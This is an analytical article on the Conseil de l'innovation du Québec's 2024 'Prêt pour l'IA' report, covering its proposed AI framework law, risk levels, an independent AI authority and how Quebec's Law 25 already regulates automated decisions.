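# The "Prêt pour l'IA" report's proposals for a Quebec AI law and an independent AI authority

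## Why the report asked for a Quebec AI law

*Prêt pour l'IA* ("Ready for AI") is a report on how the Canadian province of Quebec should govern artificial intelligence. The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec (the Conseil), which advises the provincial government on innovation, delivered it to Quebec's economy ministry in January 2024 and published it on 5 February. Its principal authors, Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy (2024), both on the Conseil's staff, made 12 main recommendations, numbered RP-1 to RP-12, and 25 complementary ones, RC-1 to RC-25. Many concern schools, research funding, culture or the labour market. The legal proposals are RP-1, which calls on the government to begin work without delay towards a framework law on AI, and RP-2, which calls on it to have an authority independent of the executive apply that law.

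A misprint on page 11 of the report labels the recommendation on modernising labour law and social policy as RP-1, when it is really RP-3. The next sentence discusses "this framework law", though the paragraph has not yet mentioned one. The boxed text on page 12 has the correct wording of both RP-1 and RP-2.

### The consultation

In April 2023, the Quebec government gave the Conseil a mandate to lead a non-partisan, transparent and inclusive public reflection on how to regulate AI. A month earlier, many researchers and executives, including the Quebec computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had called for a pause of at least six months in the development of advanced AI systems. Quebec also had an AI industry to look after, having put about 800 million Canadian dollars into AI since 2017.

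The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Rapport d'activités final* (2024) is the best source on how the consultation ran. The Conseil and the ministry chose six themes: the governance framework, investment in research and business, the state's own use of AI, work and employment, other effects on society, and Quebec's role abroad. Fifteen co-leads ran the themes, and nearly 250 experts and stakeholders took part in workshops, focus groups and interviews. An online questionnaire, open to anyone from 8 June to 14 July 2023, drew 422 valid contributions. A public forum followed on 2 November. Its usual attendance figure of about 1,500 counts registrations; about 250 people attended in person. The Conseil invited the experts, and the questionnaire's respondents selected themselves, so these numbers are evidence of a wide consultation but don't measure how many Quebecers wanted a law.

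The legal ideas came mostly from the first theme's working group, led by Anne-Sophie Hulin, a law professor at the Université de Sherbrooke, and Sophie Larivière-Mantha, president of Quebec's order of engineers. The people they consulted included the president of the Commission d'accès à l'information (CAI), the province's privacy regulator, and a director at the Autorité des marchés financiers (AMF), its financial regulator. The group finished its own report at the end of October 2023, after what it called a tight summer schedule. That report forms the core of the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Le cadre de gouvernance de l'intelligence artificielle*, a thematic file of nearly sixty pages. Chapter 1 of the final report repeats whole passages of the file, so the differences between the two are easy to spot.

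### What a framework law is

A framework law (*loi-cadre*) is a statute that sets principles, scope and powers and leaves detailed rules to later regulations. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy give Quebec's Professional Code as an example. The Code sets general conditions for professional practice and gives a supervisory office its powers, while 25 other statutes define the activities reserved to particular professions.

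An AI law on this pattern would state guiding principles, grade obligations by the risk of each use and designate the authority in charge. Rules for health, finance and other sectors would come afterwards. The working group called this a *droit commun de l'IA*, a general law of AI with the sectoral laws organized around it. It wanted one because AI is used in every sector, in ways nobody can list in advance, so each regulator has to adapt its own rules. Several public bodies had asked for common guidance to keep those rules consistent.

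### The gaps in existing law

Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy argue for a statute because existing laws are often hard to apply to AI and leave some questions without a clear answer. They accept that fundamental rights, civil liability, administrative law and the federal and provincial privacy statutes already bind people who build or use AI.

The main difficulty is proving discrimination. Suppose a landlord screens tenants with scoring software that marks down applicants from one ethnic group. Rejected applicants have a right not to be discriminated against, but to enforce it they would need to know how the software treated other people, and the landlord may not know that either. Even with that information, they would face a law that, according to the report, does not clearly define what recourse victims of algorithmic bias have, how to demonstrate the bias or how to repair the harm. The law also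 has yet to settle how to divide responsibility when a developer, a vendor, the business that installs the system and a professional who relies on its output may all have contributed to one bad decision, or how far the professional's duties extend.

Two further examples in the same passage are weaker. The first is that opaque systems complicate the law of evidence and competition law. The second is that generative AI calls the idea of copyright into question, because developers train it on vast amounts of material without prior consent. But copyright is a federal matter, as the Conseil acknowledges in its thematic file, so no Quebec statute could reform it.

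Quebec could legislate on proof and remedies, but the final report proposes less on them than the working group did. The group had suggested a right to object to AI systems, even for people the system did not directly affect. It wanted rules of evidence that favour citizens, with a lighter or reversed burden of proof, to offset the imbalance between an individual and the operator of an opaque system. It also wanted the law to recognise collective harm, including harm to groups that fall outside the traditional grounds of discrimination. In return, organisations would be presumed to comply with the law if they met technical standards at least as demanding. The group noted that this presumption and the protections for citizens would need to be balanced against each other. Chapter 1 of the final report includes none of these proposals and gives no reason for omitting them. It does assign complaints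 and sanctions to the new authority, but a statute of principles will not settle who has to prove what in court. The final report therefore retains the group's account of the problem but omits the most direct remedy.

The working group also rejected leaving the courts to fill gaps in the law case by case. It reasoned that case law develops slowly and unevenly across fields, while businesses need to know where they stand, and that relying on it would leave judges to make choices that belong in political debate. The group found technical standards and ethical codes inadequate too, because only legislation is general, binding and democratically made. Chapter 1 reaches the same conclusion from the record of digital laissez-faire. It cites the 1999 decision by Canada's broadcasting regulator not to regulate new media, and lists mass exploitation of personal data, online harassment and the collapse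 of traditional media among the results of this general approach. These harms are a reason to distrust inaction, but they do not establish that a broad statute would have prevented them.

The group took seriously the objections that a heavy or needlessly detailed law could harm innovation and that a Quebec law might duplicate the federal Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), then before Parliament as part of Bill C-27. Several of its experts judged that protection of the public and legal certainty outweighed both objections, though the group gave no estimate of the costs.

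### Whether rules would help firms innovate

Besides arguing that the costs are bearable, Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy maintain in Chapter 1 that a legal framework would help firms grow, because a company that understands its present and future legal environment can make better decisions about AI. They cite Michael Porter, a specialist in national industrial strategy, who argued that properly designed environmental standards can trigger innovations that lower a product's total cost or raise its value. For example, Dutch rules on agricultural chemicals led flower growers to develop closed-loop greenhouses, where plants grow in water and rock wool instead of soil. This lowers the risk of infestation, so growers need less fertiliser and pesticide and can reuse the water that carries these chemicals.

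The flower growers gained because a restriction pushed them into a process that used less of something they had to buy. The argument about AI firms relies on a different mechanism, legal certainty. Requiring a company to tell customers that they are talking to a chatbot does not reduce the inputs it buys. The requirement might increase trust and therefore sales, but chapter 1 has no data on that from AI or any other digital industry. Porter's claim also applied only to well-designed regulation, and one success does not show how often firms recover the cost of regulation.

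The working group had a closer comparison in pharmaceuticals, cars, aviation and finance, which are all innovative and strictly regulated. These industries make it hard to argue that regulation and innovation are incompatible, but they don't show whether the rules caused any of the innovation.

A footnote in chapter 1 supports the other side, reporting that many small and medium-sized firms were already having trouble with Quebec's new privacy requirements because they lacked skills and money. Firms of that size make up most of the province's economy, and "Prêt pour l'IA" therefore proposes adjusting penalties to the size of the business and helping businesses comply. The working group more bluntly called it perilous for Quebec to be excessively restrictive compared with other jurisdictions.

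A framework law that leaves detailed duties to later regulations also delays most of the certainty about what it requires. The working group had made a similar criticism of AIDA, which left its key category, "high-impact systems", undefined and set no deadline for the regulations that would define it. Chapter 1 sets no deadline either, but the Quebec proposal answers part of the criticism because an independent body would draft the rules after public consultation, whereas AIDA kept that power within the federal executive.

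### Quebec's power to legislate, and over whom

Canada's constitution divides lawmaking between the federal Parliament and the provinces and does not assign AI exclusively to either. Each may legislate on AI if it ties the law to a subject it controls. On Quebec's power to legislate, the final report relies in a footnote on a September 2023 article in the magazine *Policy Options* by Benoît Pelletier, a constitutional scholar at the University of Ottawa. Pelletier argued that Ottawa can regulate AI through its power over international and interprovincial trade, which the courts have limited, and that Quebec can do so through its exclusive powers over property, civil rights and local or private matters. He argued that Quebec can and must make full use of these powers. He also thought Bill C-27 was "very timid" on AI, which left the provinces ample room to lead.

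The working group reasoned in the same way, citing the Supreme Court of Canada's 2011 opinion on federal securities regulation as one source of the limits on the trade power. It inferred that AIDA would probably not have applied to a system developed, sold and used within Quebec. The group's view is not fully independent of Pelletier's, because Pelletier was among the people it consulted. Still, Quebec had set a solid precedent by using these powers for Law 25, its 2021 privacy reform. The footnote is less conclusive about what happens when both levels legislate. Where valid federal and provincial laws conflict, Canadian courts apply the federal one, and chapter 1 does not discuss how an ambitious Quebec statute would fare under that rule.

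The proposed law would cover public bodies, private organisations and individuals, whether they develop, distribute or use AI systems. The final report takes this scope almost word for word from the Conseil's thematic file, along with the argument that it sets the Quebec law apart from the federal bill, AIDA. According to the report, AIDA covered neither public bodies nor individuals. The law firm Fasken (2025) likewise describes AIDA as a framework for AI systems used "in the course of commercial activities".

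Including public bodies is the more consequential difference. The working group pointed out that the state uses AI as well as regulating it, and can commit the same abuses as a private company. It mentioned police use of invasive techniques. A law that covered only businesses would not address such abuses by the state. The working group gave much less attention to the case for covering individuals. It wrote in Chapter 1 that regulations might require them to identify and reduce risks, but did not explain what that would mean for someone using a chatbot at home.

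### The end of the federal bill

Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy assumed that a federal law was coming. They wanted Quebec's statute to harmonise with it and with international standards, to avoid a patchwork of rules and hidden barriers to trade. They wrote that Quebec should not contradict Canadian norms but could go beyond them.

Parliament never passed the proposed federal AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). The government tabled it in the House of Commons in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27 (Attard-Frost, 2025, *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*). At the end of 2024, the House industry committee was still reviewing the bill clause by clause, according to Gowling WLG. On 6 January 2025, the Governor General granted Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's request to prorogue Parliament, which ended the session. Blakes' *Digital Policy Issues Face Uncertain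 Future After Prorogation of Parliament* (2025) explains that every pending bill died and that a government that wanted one back would have to reintroduce it and start again from first reading. A quick revival became even less likely when a snap election was called on 23 March for 28 April (Wagner, 2025).

The loss of AIDA both helped and hurt the case for a Quebec law. A provincial law no longer risked duplicating AIDA, and it might fill a larger gap, since commercial uses of AI no longer had a prospective federal statute either. But the report had promised firms a law aligned with Ottawa's, and in early 2025 there was no federal AI legislation to align with. A Quebec statute would have bound companies in Montreal to duties that no federal AI act imposed on their competitors in Toronto, creating the fragmentation that the report's proposal was meant to avoid. That left Quebec to harmonise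 mainly with international technical standards and the European Union's AI Act, which the working group had already judged the most promising model. The group had also urged Quebec to open talks with the other provinces, but chapter 1 of the final report did not take up that suggestion.

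## The proposed rules and the body that would enforce them

### Four levels of risk

Like the federal bill and the European Union's AI Act, the framework law would set stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy sketch four levels:

| Risk level | What the law would do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Ban the use | Surveillance of a population; manipulation of children or vulnerable people; scoring citizens on their behaviour |
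| High | Impose binding rules | Biometric identification in regulated sectors such as aviation or health; managing infrastructure |
| Limited | Set minimum standards of transparency | A chatbot, whose operator would have to tell customers that they are not talking to a person |
| Minimal or none | Add no specific controls | A restaurant booking tool; software that sorts products coming off an assembly line |

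The levels apply to uses because the same technology can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. Image recognition can sort planks in a sawmill or pick faces out of a crowd, and a rule about image recognition in general would treat both the same way. Grading AI by use also lets the state concentrate its resources where AI most threatens human rights.

"Prêt pour l'IA" applies this reasoning to health care, where systems can carry different levels of risk. It considers it very risky to infer from screenshots whether a worker has burnout or a mental illness, because the algorithms are imprecise and misuse of the result could devastate the person's life. It considers software that plans staff schedules or does a first screening for skin cancer less dangerous.

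Most of the law's binding duties would apply at the high-risk level, but the report defines that level only by examples, which changed during drafting. In the thematic file of the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, the working group listed biometric identification, infrastructure management and use in regulated sectors such as aviation as separate examples. The final report combines the first and last into a single example, biometric identification in regulated sectors. Facial recognition in a shopping centre is therefore high-risk under the working group's wording but may not be under the final report's. The change could be an editing error, since the surrounding text contains no argument for a narrower category.

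The working group had also suggested criteria for classifying systems:

- whether a system can affect one group of people disproportionately;
- whether people can escape its results;
- whether there is an imbalance of power to their disadvantage;
- how hard it would be to correct the effects on fundamental rights, the environment, democracy or the rule of law.

A landlord's tenant-scoring software would plausibly meet the first three criteria. The criteria would have given legislators a starting point, but the final report omits them. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy concede that ranking risks will be difficult and that the whole framework's effectiveness depends on it.

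The proposals leave open who would classify a given product. Regulations could oblige organisations to identify, assess and reduce the risks of their own systems, and the proposed authority could revise the classification as AI grows more capable. But if developers make the first assessment, they have an obvious interest in rating the risk low. The working group wanted at least the revisions to be independent of the companies that build or use the systems. The report also leaves the binding duties to later regulations.

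The working group recorded a deeper objection, taken from the law professor Teresa Scassa. Once regulators accept some harm, such as algorithmic bias, as part of how a technology works, they may weigh it against economic benefits and come to treat it as normal. Banning the worst uses only partly answers this objection, because most disputes about bias will concern uses the law allows.

### The exception for foundation models

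A foundation model has no single intended use, so it has no obvious place on a scale of uses. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy write that prudence could require specific rules for such systems, including GPT-3, LLaMA and DALL-E, to avoid a loss of control.

The working group gives three reasons for the exception. First, errors and biases in a foundation model reappear in every application built on it. If a landlord's scoring tool inherits a bias this way, a rule that binds only the landlord does not fix the foundation model. Second, widespread reliance on one model could make many organisations act alike at the same time, which in finance might destabilise the economy. Third, these models have abilities that their designers did not plan.

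These are good reasons to regulate the developer as well as the user. The final report does not say what the developer would have to do, or how powerful a model must be before the exception applies. Its only figure is GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, which a footnote cites to illustrate vast training data, although parameters measure the model's size. It also does not explain how a provincial regulator would enforce such rules against developers abroad.

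### Transparency

Transparency is the only guiding principle with a recommendation of its own. Under RC-2, Quebec would write it into the framework law, as most consultation participants wanted. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy suggest two legal requirements that could follow from it. People receiving a service from a public body or a business would have a right to be told explicitly when they are interacting with an AI system. Producers of AI-generated content would have to disclose its origin, as a defence against deepfakes.

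The right to know would not cover people who are harmed by an AI system without interacting with it. For example, a tenant rejected on the basis of an AI score may have dealt only with the landlord. The working group had proposed requiring organisations to tell users about an AI system whenever it affected their rights. That would help such tenants if "user" includes the people a system assesses. The final report comes closer to this for the state's own services, where it proposes that citizens and public employees have the right to know that a particular system plays a part in a service that concerns them, whether or not they interact with it.

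The disclosure duty would work better on honest producers than dishonest ones, because someone who fabricates a politician's speech to deceive voters has no reason to label it. "Prêt pour l'IA" does not discuss whether the duty would extend to the companies that make the tools or to the platforms that spread the result.

### Turning principles into duties

The law's other principles would come largely from the Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, which experts and citizens drew up in 2017 and 2018. Its ten headings are well-being, autonomy, privacy, solidarity, democratic participation, equity, diversity, prudence, responsibility and sustainable development. Unlike the OECD, UNESCO and Canadian federal lists that the report prints alongside it, the Declaration has no heading for transparency. The principles would be the basis for minimum criteria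 and guide the interpretation of other laws that apply to AI.

In a footnote, Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy acknowledge that both the public service and the private sector consider the Declaration's difficulty of application one of its main weaknesses. A software company cannot tell from the principle of "solidarity," for example, which test to run before a launch. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy point to a prototype code of ethics in which researchers and Quebec's professional orders turned the Declaration's principles into specific amendments to the codes that bind professionals in health and human relations. The prototype is a helpful example of the drafting involved, but it started from existing codes that the orders already enforced. Most AI companies have no such code or order, so the framework law would have to supply both the duties and the supervision.

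Audits are one way to check compliance. A public or private auditor would compare a system with expert standards, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization, and might then certify it. The audit could cover technical qualities, such as reliability, or effects in a particular field, such as elections. If Quebec used audits, regulations would have to specify who may perform them, against which standards, and whether they take place before deployment, afterwards or in response to a complaint. Riskier systems would get more thorough audits.

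The quality of an audit is limited by the standard it applies. The working group favoured technical standards as a complement to law, but it also reported criticism that industry dominates their drafting and that human rights are not the main concern of the bodies that write them. A system could therefore pass an audit of its reliability even if its use was unfair. Certification can also be expensive for small firms.

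Penalties would vary with the risk of the system and the size of the offender, to deter technology giants from taking excessive risks without discouraging start-ups from setting up in Quebec. These factors can conflict, because a small firm can run a dangerous system, and the report neither ranks them nor sets amounts. The working group worried more that companies would treat fines as an operating expense, a problem it knew from environmental regulation. It wanted the law to include non-monetary sanctions, such as orders to withdraw a system from the market or destroy a model. The final report recommends only that sanctions be dissuasive enough to work.

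### The state's own systems

The rules for public bodies are more concrete, perhaps because the government can impose many of them on itself without waiting for a statute. According to the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Le cadre de l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle par l'état*, participants at a workshop in June 2023 worried that nobody would be accountable for harm caused by the state's AI systems. They wanted a framework that designated a responsible person, and a way for citizens to reach a human when an AI system's answer was unsatisfactory. None of the final report's 37 recommendations includes such access to a human.

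RC-21 calls for a public register of AI systems in the public administration. It would describe each system's main characteristics, purpose, actions and effects, using information that the Ministry of Cybersecurity and Digital Technology had already begun to collect. The Quebec government later required public bodies to declare their AI projects, which is a precondition for such a register. The working group had wanted a register of high-risk systems throughout Quebec, open to the public or at least to regulators. The final report does not propose a register for private companies, so the proposed authority would have to find their high-risk systems by other means.

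RC-22 proposes Quebec versions of two federal instruments. The first, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, lets an AI system make a final decision only if the decision will have a low impact, according to Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy. Federal institutions must disclose their use of AI to the people affected, and for systems with a greater potential impact they may have to commission an expert review and publish the results. The second, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, helps institutions apply the directive with more than 50 questions on a system's risks and more than 30 on ways to reduce them.

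Quebec's version of the federal directive would cover every AI system in the public administration, including chatbots, whereas the federal one covers only administrative decisions, such as whether to issue a permit. An independent third party would periodically evaluate systems that could seriously affect citizens or public employees, both before and after deployment. It would check that they work properly, respect people's rights, make sound predictions or fair decisions, and can withstand cyberattacks. Public bodies would publish the results, and suppliers could not invoke trade secrets or licence terms to block an evaluation. This last condition addresses the opacity that makes discrimination hard to prove, but only for systems supplied to the state.

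These instruments would strengthen the rules for public bodies until the framework law took over.

### What the proposed authority would do

The authority proposed in RP-2 would inspect organisations, monitor their compliance, issue certifications, handle complaints, draft regulations and impose administrative sanctions, which are penalties a regulator imposes itself, without a criminal prosecution. It would also follow technical developments, educate the public and help organisations meet their obligations.

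One body would thus receive complaints, investigate them and punish offenders under rules it had drafted. The working group saw the danger in this and wanted inspection, complaints and sanctions to be completely separate. Some of its members also suggested making an administrative tribunal's decisions final, subject only to the Superior Court's supervisory power, to avoid adding layers of appeal. The final report lists the functions without separating them and does not discuss appeals. A company facing a large penalty would probably raise both issues first.

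Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy also want the AI authority to run regulatory sandboxes. In a sandbox, a company tests a product on a small scale for a limited time, supervised by the regulator and exempt from some of the usual rules. The regulator learns whether its rules suit the technology. They cite the sandbox of Canada's securities regulators, where financial technology companies can get exemptions faster and more easily than through the usual procedure. For AI, the authority would also need to decide which protections a company could never suspend, since the people affected by a test may not have agreed to take part.

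### Who would write the regulations

The argument for delegating rule-making is that an expert body would have the necessary knowledge and could act quickly. AI systems change fast, and a use that looks harmless today may need a higher classification once they become more powerful. The body could revise the classification by regulation, whereas changing a list fixed in the statute would require a new act.

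This argument supports using regulations, but a minister can make regulations too. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy expect independence itself to make the authority more agile and innovative, but don't explain why it would. A better reason for independence is that the law would also bind public bodies, so a government that controlled the rules would be regulating itself.

The report also leaves unclear how much power the authority would have over regulations. RP-2 would let it "recommend and draft" them, and the accompanying text proposes to delegate regulatory power "at least in part". The working group more plainly wanted the authority to *adopt* regulations. If it could only draft them and ministers decided whether to adopt them, the government could still delay or weaken rules inconvenient for its own departments.

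"Prêt pour l'IA" cites the AMF and the Office des professions, which supervises Quebec's system of regulated professions, as precedents for such delegation. The AMF is an independent body with specialised expertise and extensive powers. It applies statutes on insurers, securities, deposit institutions and credit assessment, among others, several of which give it specific regulatory powers. The Office also has regulatory functions under the Professional Code.

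Both examples show that Quebec can give a specialised body broad responsibilities. But the AMF oversees a single sector, and the Office deals with defined professions. The proposed authority would have to understand AI in hospitals, banks, schools and rental housing, and would cover individuals as well as organisations. It would need help from regulators that already know those fields.

### Working with existing regulators

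The authority would therefore coordinate a network that would include the CAI, the AMF, the provincial ombudsman, the human rights commission and the consumer protection office, each working within its own field. The authority could direct their efforts on AI, help them update their rules and support their inspections and investigations. It would also work with regulators outside Quebec. For example, if an AI system violated Quebecers' privacy, the authority might investigate the company responsible together with the CAI and the federal privacy commissioner.

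This design would use existing expertise and should reduce contradictory rules, but members of the working group warned that it could duplicate other institutions, add bureaucracy and cost a great deal. The group replied that the authority should fill gaps and support existing regulators without replacing or weakening them. That aim is sensible, but the final report gives the authority a mandate both to direct other regulators and to assist them. It offers no rule for which body prevails if, for example, the authority and the AMF disagree about a bank's credit-scoring system.

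### Public control over the authority

Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy accept that delegating so much power requires transparency and accountability. The authority would consult citizens, the AI sector and other stakeholders on every draft regulation. The framework law could also provide for a periodic review of the authority's statutes, so that Quebec could give it new tasks or transfer existing ones elsewhere. The working group had asked for a stronger check, a periodic parliamentary review of the law, the regulations and the authority's decisions. The final report suggests that the National Assembly assign AI to an existing committee or create a multi-party group like the one British parliamentarians formed in 2017, but it does not propose that either one review the authority.

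RC-3 would add a permanent forum where the AI sector, regulators and civil society could discuss AI, possibly under the authority's direction. Its model is the consultation forum of Quebec's health and welfare commissioner, in which 18 citizens from across the province and nine experts serve three-year terms and meet three to five times a year. RC-3 does not guarantee citizens a similar majority, and without one the companies with the most time and money to spend on AI policy could dominate the discussion. The commissioner also chooses what that forum discusses. If the proposed authority did the same, it would control the agenda of a body meant to keep it in touch with public expectations.

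### A body still to be chosen

The working group recommended creating a new entity. The final report refers to one "chosen or created", which would also allow an existing regulator to be expanded. It cites Spain, which set up an AI supervisory agency in August 2023, and France, which was considering giving the role to its data protection regulator. A new body could be built around AI expertise, while an existing one would have staff and procedures from the start. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy do not compare these advantages, and they leave the choice, along with the authority's precise powers and resources, to further work that should begin quickly.

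"Prêt pour l'IA" gives no budget for the authority either, although it proposes at least 100 to 120 million Canadian dollars a year for AI projects in the public sector. The working group considered adequate funding essential to a regulator's independence and effectiveness. Experts would be expensive to hire. According to the report, recent AI graduates with a master's or doctorate can start at 150,000 or 200,000 dollars, which the government struggles to match.

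To keep the work moving in the meantime, RP-12 recommended that the government create a transitional steering committee within three months of receiving the report, by about April 2024. The committee would bring together AI experts, public servants, regulators and representatives of business and civil society. Its main task would be to write an action plan setting out who would carry out each recommendation and when. It could also alert the government to urgent problems, publish guidance on good practice and help parliamentarians prepare the framework law.

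"Prêt pour l'IA" calls the committee a "beta" version of the proposed authority, though the committee's suggested tasks are all advisory, with no power to inspect or punish anyone. The working group expected the committee to disband once the law and the permanent authority were in place.

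## What Law 25 already covers and what it leaves out

Quebec already had binding rules for many AI systems before the Conseil proposed a framework law. Law 25, the province's 2021 privacy reform, applies whenever an AI system uses personal information. The National Assembly passed it on 21 September 2021, and it received assent the next day, according to the Gazette officielle du Québec's *Act to modernize legislative provisions as regards the protection of personal information* (2021). It amended the access act for public bodies and the private-sector act for businesses. The Commission d'accès à l'information du Québec's *Loi sur la protection des renseignements personnels dans le secteur privé* (2023), a table of the old and new wording, shows that the private-sector changes took effect in stages from September 2021 to September 2024. Fasken's *Act respecting the protection of personal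 information in the private sector annotated* confirms that most of the provisions that matter for AI came into force on 22 September 2023.

That was four months before "Prêt pour l'IA" reached the government, yet the report contains little about these rules. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy note that federal and Quebec privacy statutes apply to AI systems and that small firms have trouble with the new requirements. They also write that some people do not understand why an AI system made a particular decision about them, but they do not mention that Law 25 had just given some of those people a right to an explanation.

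### Decisions made by software alone

The central rule for businesses is section 12.1 of the *Act respecting the protection of personal information in the private sector* (LégisQuébec, 1993). It applies when a business uses personal information to make a decision "based exclusively on an automated processing of such information". Personal information is any information that relates to a natural person and allows someone to identify that person, directly or indirectly.

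The business must tell the person that the decision was automated no later than when it communicates the decision. It does not have to warn the person beforehand, and section 12.1 does not let the person insist on a human decision.

If the person asks, the business must also disclose the personal information it used, along with the reasons and the principal factors and parameters that led to the decision. A bank that refused a loan this way might have to explain that missed payments counted heavily against the applicant, but it would not have to disclose how its software treated other applicants. The rejected tenants described earlier would therefore learn why the software marked each of them down, but would lack the comparison they need to prove discrimination.

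On request, the business must also inform the person of the right to have the information corrected. If the software misread a date and found a three-year gap in someone's employment, that person could have the date corrected, but section 12.1 does not expressly require the business to reconsider the decision. Section 11 requires businesses to use accurate, up-to-date information in decisions about people and to keep it for at least a year afterwards, so the evidence should still be available if someone challenges a decision.

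Finally, the business must let the person submit observations to an employee who can review the decision. A call-centre agent who can only repeat the result would not be enough. But the section sets no deadline for a reply and does not guarantee a new decision.

Section 65.2 of the access act is the equivalent for public bodies and took effect on the same day. By the time of the final report, public bodies already had to offer access to a human for exclusively automated decisions, as the Conseil's workshop participants had wanted. The Gouvernement du Québec's information sheet *Décision fondée exclusivement sur un traitement automatisé de renseignements personnels* helps public bodies check whether a decision they plan to automate falls under section 65.2.

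Both sections apply only to decisions that are "exclusively" automated. In the thematic file of the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, several members of the working group criticised the provisions as restrictive because they don't protect people when only part of a decision is automated.

### Duties that apply even when a person decides

Other parts of Law 25 apply whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Under section 3.3 of the private-sector act, a business must carry out a privacy impact assessment whenever it plans to buy, build or substantially change an information system that handles personal information, which would include buying software that reads CVs. The business must consult its privacy officer from the start, and the depth of the assessment depends on the sensitivity, amount and purpose of the information. Law 25 also requires an assessment before personal information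 leaves Quebec, which can happen when an AI tool runs on foreign servers.

Law 25's privacy impact assessments are a limited check on AI. Businesses carry out their own, and section 3.3 does not require them to publish the results. The assessments are also about privacy, so they may miss a system that handles personal data lawfully but discriminates, for example by ranking women below men.

The act also limits the information a business can feed into an AI system. A business may collect only what it needs for purposes it has already determined. It generally can't turn away job applicants because they withheld information, unless the information is necessary for the contract or the law authorises its collection. In case of doubt, the act treats the information as unnecessary. A business normally needs consent to use information for a new purpose. The exceptions include purposes with a direct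 and relevant connection to the original one, and research or statistics that use de-identified information. A company that wanted to train a hiring model on old job applications would need the applicants' consent unless an exception applied.

The act defines profiling as collecting and using personal information to assess a person's characteristics, such as work performance, health, economic situation or behaviour. Businesses that collect information with technology capable of profiling must first tell people about it and how to activate the profiling functions, which implies that those functions are off by default. The working group objected that Law 25 does not restrict the use of sensitive information, particularly in profiling. This is somewhat overstated, since the act classes medical and biometric information as sensitive and, with some exceptions, requires express consent to use it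 for a new purpose. But the act has no list of profiles that a business may never create, whereas the framework law would ban some uses outright.

Quebec's statute on information technology, which Law 25 also amended, sets further duties for biometrics. Before verifying people's identity from their faces or fingerprints, an organisation must inform the CAI and obtain each person's express consent. It must also report a new biometric database to the CAI at least 60 days before putting it into service. In February 2025, the CAI applied these rules to the grocery company Metro, which planned to use facial recognition against shoplifting. It barred Metro from launching the system without customers' express consent. Because shoplifters are unlikely to consent, existing law can stop facial recognition in a shop, a use that may fall outside the final report's wording of "high-risk".

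### Penalties and the CAI's powers

The CAI can inspect businesses, investigate them after a complaint or on its own initiative, and order them to correct what they are doing. Since September 2023, it has also been able to impose administrative penalties of up to 10 million Canadian dollars or 2% of a company's worldwide turnover for the previous year, whichever is greater. It can penalize a company for failing to tell someone about an exclusively automated decision or to let that person submit observations. Some breaches, such as unlawfully collecting or using personal information, can instead be prosecuted, and a court can then impose a fine of up to 25 million dollars or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The administrative penalties do not apply to public bodies, and the highest fine they face for a first offence under the access act is 150,000 dollars.

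This system already does some of what the Conseil wanted from AI penalties. The turnover formula makes the penalties significant even for technology giants, and the CAI must consider an offender's ability to pay. The official who imposes an administrative penalty can't be a member of the CAI's oversight or adjudicative division, which partly addresses the working group's concern about one body investigating, judging and punishing the same company.

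Victims have fewer practical options. They can complain to the CAI or sue, and a court must award at least 1,000 dollars in punitive damages if the infringement was intentional or resulted from gross fault. That sum would not pay for a lawsuit over opaque software. The working group suggested studying two models that could help. The federal Court Challenges Program funds some constitutional cases, and Quebec's labour standards board investigates workers' complaints and can take over their cases. Neither model appears in chapter 1 of the final report.

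### Law 25 and the framework law compared

| | Law 25 | The final report's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Use of personal information; for sections 12.1 and 65.2, also a decision with no human involvement | The risk of the use, with or without personal information |
| Notice | By the time the person learns of an exclusively automated decision | When someone interacts with an AI system; for state services, when a system plays a part |
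| Explanation | Reasons and main factors, on request | No specific right to reasons in the outline of the framework law |
| Access to a human | Observations to an employee able to review the decision | None among the 37 recommendations |
| Assessment | The organisation's own privacy impact assessment | Possible duty to assess all risks; independent evaluation of the state's most serious systems |
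| Who has duties | Businesses and public bodies that handle personal information | Developers, distributors and users of AI, including individuals |
| Maximum penalty | Fixed amounts or a share of turnover | No amounts; penalties would vary with risk and size |

Law 25 offers a person who has just received an automated refusal more than the report's specific proposals do. Replacing sections 12.1 and 65.2 with a general duty of transparency would weaken that person's protection, so a framework law would need to operate alongside those sections.

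The framework law would add most at an earlier stage, when companies design and test a system. The working group pointed out that Law 25 has no standards for the designers of AI systems and no provisions on the quality or relevance of the data used to train and validate them. The accuracy rule in section 11 covers only the information about the person whose case is being decided, while a model is trained on information about thousands of other people. If a company trains a model on years of biased hiring decisions, the model can reproduce the bias even when the CV it assesses is accurate.

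The group also complained that Law 25 has no provisions on how companies may extract data, for example by copying it from websites. Existing rules partly fill this gap. Businesses must normally collect personal information from the person concerned, and even under the older act the CAI took action in 2021 against Clearview AI, which had built a facial recognition database from photographs posted online. But the CAI acts in such cases after the company has copied the data, and general rules give developers little guidance on what they may take.

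Reliance on consent is a more basic weakness. The working group observed that people can rarely give truly informed consent to AI using their information, partly because the systems are complex and companies do not always disclose how they work. Bans and mandatory tests would protect people regardless of what they had agreed to.

### One job application, three systems

Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy do not include hiring in their examples of high-risk uses, although the European Union's AI Act, the working group's preferred model, treats recruitment software as high-risk. A Quebec law might do the same, but the report does not settle the question.

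When software alone rejects a job applicant, all of section 12.1 applies. The employer must tell her that the decision was automated and, if she asks, explain it. She can have errors corrected and present her case to someone who can review the decision. The employer must also have assessed the privacy risks when it acquired the system. If the framework law classed hiring as high-risk, it could require the employer to have the software tested for discrimination before using it, which could protect applicants who don't think to ask for an explanation. It could also place duties on the company that sold the software.

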